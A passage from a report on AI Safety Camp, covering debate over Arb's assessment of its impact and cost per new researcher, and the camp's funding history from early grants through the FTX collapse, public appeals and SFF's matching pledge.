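Charlie Steiner's interviews, reported in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), also suggest that conversion is too narrow a measure. Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, talked to some of the participants and mentors from the early editions. Before the interviews, he guessed that 35% of the camp's value came from signalling ability to employers and funders, 25% from the research itself and 15% from learning. Afterwards, he put testing one's fit first at 35%, followed by signalling at 30% and research at 15%. The percentages are his own impressions, and he had not spoken to the organisers or to anyone from AISC6.

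Most of the people Steiner met had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment. They valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI, and some discovered that alignment research was not for them, which he counted as a success. Mentors mattered surprisingly little. Most did not put in much time and served as occasional advisers and useful proofreaders. This is mildly encouraging for the later format, which has no mentors, although we can't infer much from it about how much an attentive mentor would add.

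Even people who did change career direction usually had help from elsewhere. Jacques Thibodeau left his job, spent four months on an AISC6 project and met people at EleutherAI through his mentors. He took an introductory course alongside the project, then attended MATS twice and received a grant for independent research. AISC came first, but the other programmes could reasonably count him among their successes too.

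### Who paid for the assessment, and which camps it describes

AISC commissioned the work and paid Arb $10,000. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp, and the assessment uses Leech as its example of a typical researcher for whom AISC was pivotal. Only four or five survey respondents gave that answer (the assessment gives both numbers), so at least a fifth of those answers came from a director of the firm. Leech handed the investigation to Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. Ellen accepted that the arrangement was a reason to take the results "with a grain of salt". The 7.9% figure is less open to bias than the survey because it starts from public records, though deciding who had "plausibly" changed course took judgement.

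Jan Kulveit, who helped run AISC2, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants for anyone to evaluate them as one thing. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the tracking of AISC4 to AISC6, which were all online and more alike. Leech added that the result probably did not generalise to other editions. He thought the main thing he gained from AISC1 was permission to try, and guessed that this worked twenty times better in person.

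Even the three tracked editions differed in length and in who chose the topics, and none had research leads. The editions with research leads, AISC8 to AISC10, account for about two-thirds of all places on the first ten camps.

### Is the camp cheap?

Holton and Yagudin compared their estimate with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to people who wanted time to learn AI safety skills. These grants averaged $53,000 for a year. Even if every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have worked in the field, AISC would be cheaper in all but the most pessimistic of Arb's four cases. The comparison favours AISC partly because it leaves out the cost of later training. Grant recipients have had a year of funded training, which camp alumni may still need, and several alumni have gone on to receive such grants.

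Kidd made a similar objection to another of the assessment's comparisons, which set the $80,000 it takes to fund an existing researcher for a year against the roughly $40,000 it takes to create a new one. He said neither kind of spending was much use without the other. Holton agreed that programmes at different stages complement each other, so their costs per researcher are not directly comparable.

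Hobbhahn guessed that AISC was about fifty times cheaper than MATS. Linsefors took him to mean the cost per participant, which was between $600 and $3,000 at AISC. She guessed that MATS spent around $50,000, which would make AISC 17 to 83 times cheaper. A low cost per participant does not necessarily mean a low cost per new researcher, and it excludes the time participants give. At the current ten hours a week, 100 team members put in about 14,000 hours over an edition, or 1,400–2,800 hours for each new researcher at Arb's rates.

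Holton's estimate of the research's value fell with each correction. In the comments, he first assumed that each new researcher would do the equivalent of ten good years' work. At $30,000 per researcher, that came to 333 research years per $1 million. Joel Becker pointed out that the model Holton was borrowing discounts future work by 20% a year, so even an endless career is worth only five years, and that it counts a research engineer's work as worth a tenth of a research scientist's. Holton then counted ten years as 4.5, assumed that half of the alumni would become scientists, ignored the rest, and arrived at about 75 research years per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before someone enters the field would halve that again.

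### The short list of papers

Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of the research because they thought that would be too difficult. Thomas Kwa, the AI safety researcher who had questioned Ellen's judgement, thought this was a serious gap. A few researchers probably produce most of a field's value, so he wanted to know how much good research alumni had done rather than how many alumni there were. In the discussion of Remmelt and Linsefors's January 2024 appeal, he noted that only two of the papers the organisers listed dated from 2022 or later. One had appeared in what he called a second-tier journal and the other in a NeurIPS workshop. He thought this was a poor rate for a programme whose last edition had, by his count, 52 participants.

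Bushnaq, posting as Laplace, answered that the list contained only eight papers going back to 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. If Kwa's colleagues were right that the camp used to be good, it had been good while producing very few papers. Linsefors said that most of the value lay in what participants learned, and that the list left out everything alumni published later. She agreed with Kwa that a few people might account for most of the impact, but could not tell how far the most successful alumni would have got without AISC. Ellen said the organisers did not aim at prestigious venues and pointed to about 50 outputs, many of them forum posts.

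Bushnaq makes a good point about the rate, and Kwa's count was a little harsh. *Goal Misgeneralization* had appeared at a top conference in 2022, though the work began in 2021, and an AISC8 team had released a paper on how language-model-style networks solve mazes only a month before Kwa wrote. An AISC9 team led by Domenic Rosati has since published a method for making models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, at NeurIPS in 2024. These papers show that the newer format can produce competitive research, but not how often it does.

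Kwa read one AISC8 write-up closely, on "soft optimisation", which means designing agents that pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. He found it slightly weaker than a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks, and estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs. A team member said it was 12–15, and that they were beginners who had learned a lot. This is a respectable result for a training programme, though rather slow by the standards of a research programme.

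### Evidence on the later editions

Oliver Habryka assessed the plans and people for one camp, probably AISC8, for the Long-Term Future Fund before it began. He found the research leads markedly weaker than in earlier years and was excited by only a small fraction of the teams. The organisers cite a survey by Daniel Filan in which AISC had the highest average usefulness among alignment resources. Several participants from AISC8 and AISC9 have also credited the camp with their start in the field, though people who gained little have less reason to comment on a fundraiser. Linsefors reported that one AISC8 participant regretted joining and would have learned more by spending the time elsewhere.

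Holton wanted to repeat his analysis on AISC8 because it was large and all its participants went through the same format. Linsefors had also asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report about how much the camp had mattered to them. These interviews would address Kwa's concern about a few people producing most of the value, but they would still depend on alumni guessing what they would have done without the camp.

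## How the camp has been paid for

AISC's organisers have rarely known a year ahead whether they could afford another edition. Ellen told a prospective donor that they got by on very little money in some years, and in others unexpectedly received a large grant or a run of donations.

### Grants up to 2022

The Gran Canaria camp cost €11,572, or about €550 for each of the 21 people who came, according to the account that Linsefors co-wrote. The total excludes a few things the organisers bought themselves. Lotta and Claes Linsefors gave €4,000, Greg Colbourn €3,430, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute €3,223 and the Centre for Effective Altruism €2,961. About €2,000 was left over for the second camp.

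In spring 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $25,000 towards the Madrid camp. Oliver Habryka, then one of its managers, gave three reasons in the fund's *April 2019* grant report: participants had told him good things about the camp, Europe offered newcomers few other openings, and the camp was cheap. He worried about conflict at a residential event. He also feared that AISC might become the main centre of alignment work in Europe, where a poor camp could then do lasting damage. He wanted to talk to the organisers before renewing the grant.

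The Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp $41,000 in response to its next application. In the fund's *August 2019* report, Habryka called this the grant he was most uncertain about. He had little evidence about the previous camps and suspected that participants got too little feedback from experienced researchers. After approving the money, he discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event, a summer school with some of the same organisers, so he knew even less about the camp than he had thought. He wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more thoroughly.

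Before the third grant, of $85,000 in 2021, Habryka surveyed some past participants and spoke to alumni who had gone on to promising work. He still thought the mentoring was weak, he wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report. But some alumni described very large benefits, none reported substantial harm, and everyone he reached thought the camp had been, at worst, a slightly less valuable use of their time than the alternative. He had also come to believe that there was room for several programmes of this kind and that few existed. This is a modest case based on a small survey, but Habryka made it when he was deciding how to spend the money. He described the fund as the camp's "most central and reliable funder".

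It was no longer the largest by the following year. AI Safety Camp had received $600,000 from three main funders by July 2022:

- $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX;
- $180,000 from EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation;
- $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn.

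### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its creditors could use clawback claims to try to recover money the company had given away, so charities that had received FTX money did not know whether they could keep it. The camp's organisers froze $255,000, equal to 88% of what the Future Fund had given them, in case they had to return it.

The funding shortage led the organisers to freeze a year's salary for three staff in June 2023, and the operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Ellen wrote in their December 2023 appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, that they had decided to run AISC9 as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

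AISC9 had fewer staff and more participants than any earlier edition. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), Linsefors counted 159 participants, presumably including research leads. The two organisers had less time to question proposals than they wanted. They rejected a third of the proposals for projects to restrict AI and a fifth of the other proposals, and listed not being selective enough as one way the programme could fail.

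### Three appeals to the public

In the December 2023 appeal, the organisers set out two possible budgets for AISC10. The smaller was $58,000, almost all of it to pay two people $7,000 a month each for four months. The larger was $313,000, including $126,000 for three organisers over six months and $185,000 for stipends. The first response was €5,000 from Lucius Bushnaq, a private donor who thought it "seemed insane" that nobody was funding the camp.

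On 24 January 2024 the organisers warned that AISC9 might be the last camp. By then five more donors had pledged $7,000 on Manifund, which returns pledges if a project misses its minimum. Remmelt and Linsefors said the minimum was $28,000, so they needed another $21,000 to keep any of the money. Even then they might manage only a reduced programme, helping project leads for the first two and a half months and leaving the rest to them. They also cited Arb's preliminary estimate of the cost per new researcher.

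Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks at the organisers' request, and the fundraiser succeeded. AI Safety Camp later reported $103,000 in funding for AISC10: $65,500 from Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in "speculation grants", which SFF hands out before it finishes evaluating applicants. SFF made no main grant that year. In mid-2024 Ellen reported that the organisers had enough money for AISC10 salaries and back pay for their work on AISC9. There was less for participants, and AI Safety Camp restricted AISC10 stipends to people in low-income countries.

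Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch published the next appeal, *Funding Case*, on 23 December 2024. Four weeks later Remmelt posted it again under the title *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. The camp raised $45,115 on Manifund, against a goal of $300,000. The amount raised was about $20,000 less than in the previous fundraiser, but enough for two organisers to run AISC11.

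### What each sum would buy

The organisers priced AISC11 in four steps.

| Amount raised | Projects | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | a basic income of $18,000 for each of two organisers, without a full edition |
| $40,000 | 25 | a full edition, with $30,500 for each of two organisers |
| $70,000 | 35 | a third organiser |
| $300,000 | 40 | stipends |

The two lowest steps also relied on about $21,000 left over from earlier camps. Including that money, the first 25 projects cost roughly $2,400 each. Adding a third organiser would have allowed ten more projects at $3,000 each, while the last $230,000 would have added only five.

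Nearly all of that $230,000 was for stipends of $1,500 per project lead and $1,000 per team member, plus 9% in administrative fees. At those rates, 40 leads and 150 team members would cost about $229,000, including fees. The actual cost would probably have been lower, because the camp offers stipends only to people who say the money would help their work. The organisers put the maximum possible payout for AISC10 at $142,000.

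Remmelt (2025) posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum as *We don't want to post again*, and a reader, John Salter, asked about this imbalance. He suspected that stipends made up more than 80% of the cost and brought less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated their share of the cost at 76% and largely agreed about the benefit. She wrote that stipends came last in the budget because they were the least cost-effective part of the camp. She still thought they were worth paying if somebody wanted to fund them, and probably cost-effective for participants from low-income countries. For everyone else, she would rather have saved the money for future camps.

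The organisers had argued in the appeal that stipends held people to their commitment and spared young researchers a side job. Chris Leong, who led an AISC project on using AI to give wise advice, said his stipend had eased his money worries and let him concentrate. That is a real benefit, but, as Linsefors had in effect conceded, a donor choosing between $230,000 of stipends and several more years of organisers' salaries would have had little reason to choose the stipends.

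### The matching pledge

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) funded AISC again in 2025, with a larger award. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for AISC, out of $34.33 million for all recipients. Of the $200,000, $110,000 was a matching pledge, which SFF would pay only as other donors gave. In SFF's grant rounds, evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator.

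The whole $200,000 came from the three recommenders on one panel, the Freedom Track. The larger Main Track recommended nothing for AISC and $289,000 for MATS, for which the Freedom Track recommended nothing. A panel that recommended nothing may still have liked the applicant and expected others to fund it. Two of the three Freedom Track recommenders had already praised AISC in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and advises donors, had recommended it, and Nell Watson had thanked it for supporting several of her projects. SFF published totals by panel, not by person, so outsiders can't tell how much either of them contributed to the award. AI Standards Lab, which began as an AISC8 project, received $328,000 jointly with its founder's research group, more than the camp did.

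The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) let applicants choose whether to take part of their award as a match, and it raised the evaluations of those who did. The match is therefore weaker evidence of SFF's confidence in AI Safety Camp than the camp suggested to donors. The organisers gave a better reason to donate when they said that, without donations, SFF would keep the matching money for a while and then spend it elsewhere.

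By the time AISC11's projects had passed screening, the drive had raised $20,000 of the $110,000 needed to claim the full match. Two donors gave a total of $15,000 for projects to stop or pause AI, and a third gave $5,000 without conditions. The organisers had offered to earmark gifts for particular areas in 2023, then argued during the AISC11 appeal that doing so could cause conflict within the camp, but they were now accepting earmarked gifts of $5,000 or more. They planned to spend SFF's matching money on stipends for participants from low-income countries, teams' expenses and a $10,000 rise in salaries.

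The remaining $90,000 of the match became the target for AISC12. In late January 2026, the camp's Manifund page had a minimum of $20,000, a deadline of 6 March and no pledges. SFF's offer ran until 31 March. AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 for a basic edition, including up to $1,000 per project for software and computing, or $180,000 to also plan further ahead and hire another organiser. Those sums evidently include the match, since $90,000 doubled is $180,000. A basic edition would then need $63,000 from donors, more than the AISC11 appeal had raised. It is unclear how much the AISC12 appeal raised, though the organisers evidently had enough to plan for applications in November.

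### Why institutional funders held back

Among the funders, Habryka has explained his reasons most fully, first in the LTFF reports and later in his objections to the weaker project leads and to Ellen. Most of the other reasons come from the organisers, who were reporting or guessing at what funders thought.

One evaluator had handled the camp's applications to both SFF and the LTFF. The organisers said he was too busy to assess the new one but guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects or in the area for restricting AI. If they reported him accurately, one person's guess hurt the camp's chances with two of its three main funders. SFF's feedback in the AISC10 round was friendlier. One comment came from a "big believer in this project", and the rest was a general explanation that SFF had about a hundred applicants and less money to give out.

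Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, had never been a major supporter of the camp. Ellen gave three reasons in the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*. Open Philanthropy's programmes were for individuals early in their careers, university courses and schemes that select "highly talented" young people, and AISC was none of these. He had also heard that another organisation had to adopt research areas favoured by Open Philanthropy's staff to get its money, which he and Linsefors were unwilling to do. Finally, he had criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI labs, in a way he admitted was "quite in your face".

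These are Ellen's guesses about Open Philanthropy. The camp had sent it only one brief application, in early 2023, to replace the frozen FTX funds, and was turned down. Linsefors was preparing another in 2024. Open Philanthropy did give $200,000 to the AISC8 policy project after the project left the camp, so it was willing to fund work that began there.

The camp's openness also makes it hard to persuade grant-makers to fund it. Projects that meet the minimum standard don't compete for places, and Linsefors was not surprised that someone reading the list would find most of them unimpressive. She expected people to disagree about which ones were good, and thought a newcomer could learn from a mediocre project. Funders who want to train people can accept mediocre projects, but those who want research have reason to fund something else. The organisers also admitted that they had spent little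 time getting to know funders or explaining their views to them.

EA Funds has since announced that the LTFF, the camp's most regular early backer, is closing. It said a new Transformative AI Fund, with full-time staff, will also support efforts to bring people into the field, so the camp's organisers may be able to apply there.

### The case donors make

Mowshowitz called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing" in November 2024 and said that if he were to back a programme for bringing in new talent, he would start there. His recommendation opened with "By all accounts", so he was relying on what others had told him. The organisers have put the recommendation on every fundraising page since.

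Several alumni gave money or urged others to. Jay Bailey thought AISC produced AI safety researchers more cost-effectively than any other programme he knew, though he said this was "largely based on vibes". Tristan Williams, who led the AISC9 project on contacting legislators, doubted that stipends made sense but thought the case for paying the organisers was obvious. He believed that SPAR, another part-time research programme, would have found him too inexperienced to lead a project, whereas AISC judged him largely on his idea. Leong also donated, but wanted the camp to select projects more strictly, arguing that newcomers are poorly placed to judge which ones matter. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a plausible account of how it would help.

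To donors without a personal connection to the camp, the organisers argued that keeping a programme running is cheaper than restarting it. If governments and large institutions begin spending heavily on AI safety, they will need people quickly, and a camp whose organisers have moved to other jobs could not supply them. This argument justifies paying a few salaries, which is roughly what donors have funded, but does little to justify a $300,000 budget.

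Small donors also watched what the larger ones did. Austin Chen gave a little to reward past work, but hesitated to give more, partly because he did not understand why other donors were holding back. Another donor, Jason, had the same doubt and offered to donate only if others gave about thirty times as much. Bushnaq thought the usual funders had been wrong about the camp since its first edition, and was inclined to ignore them.
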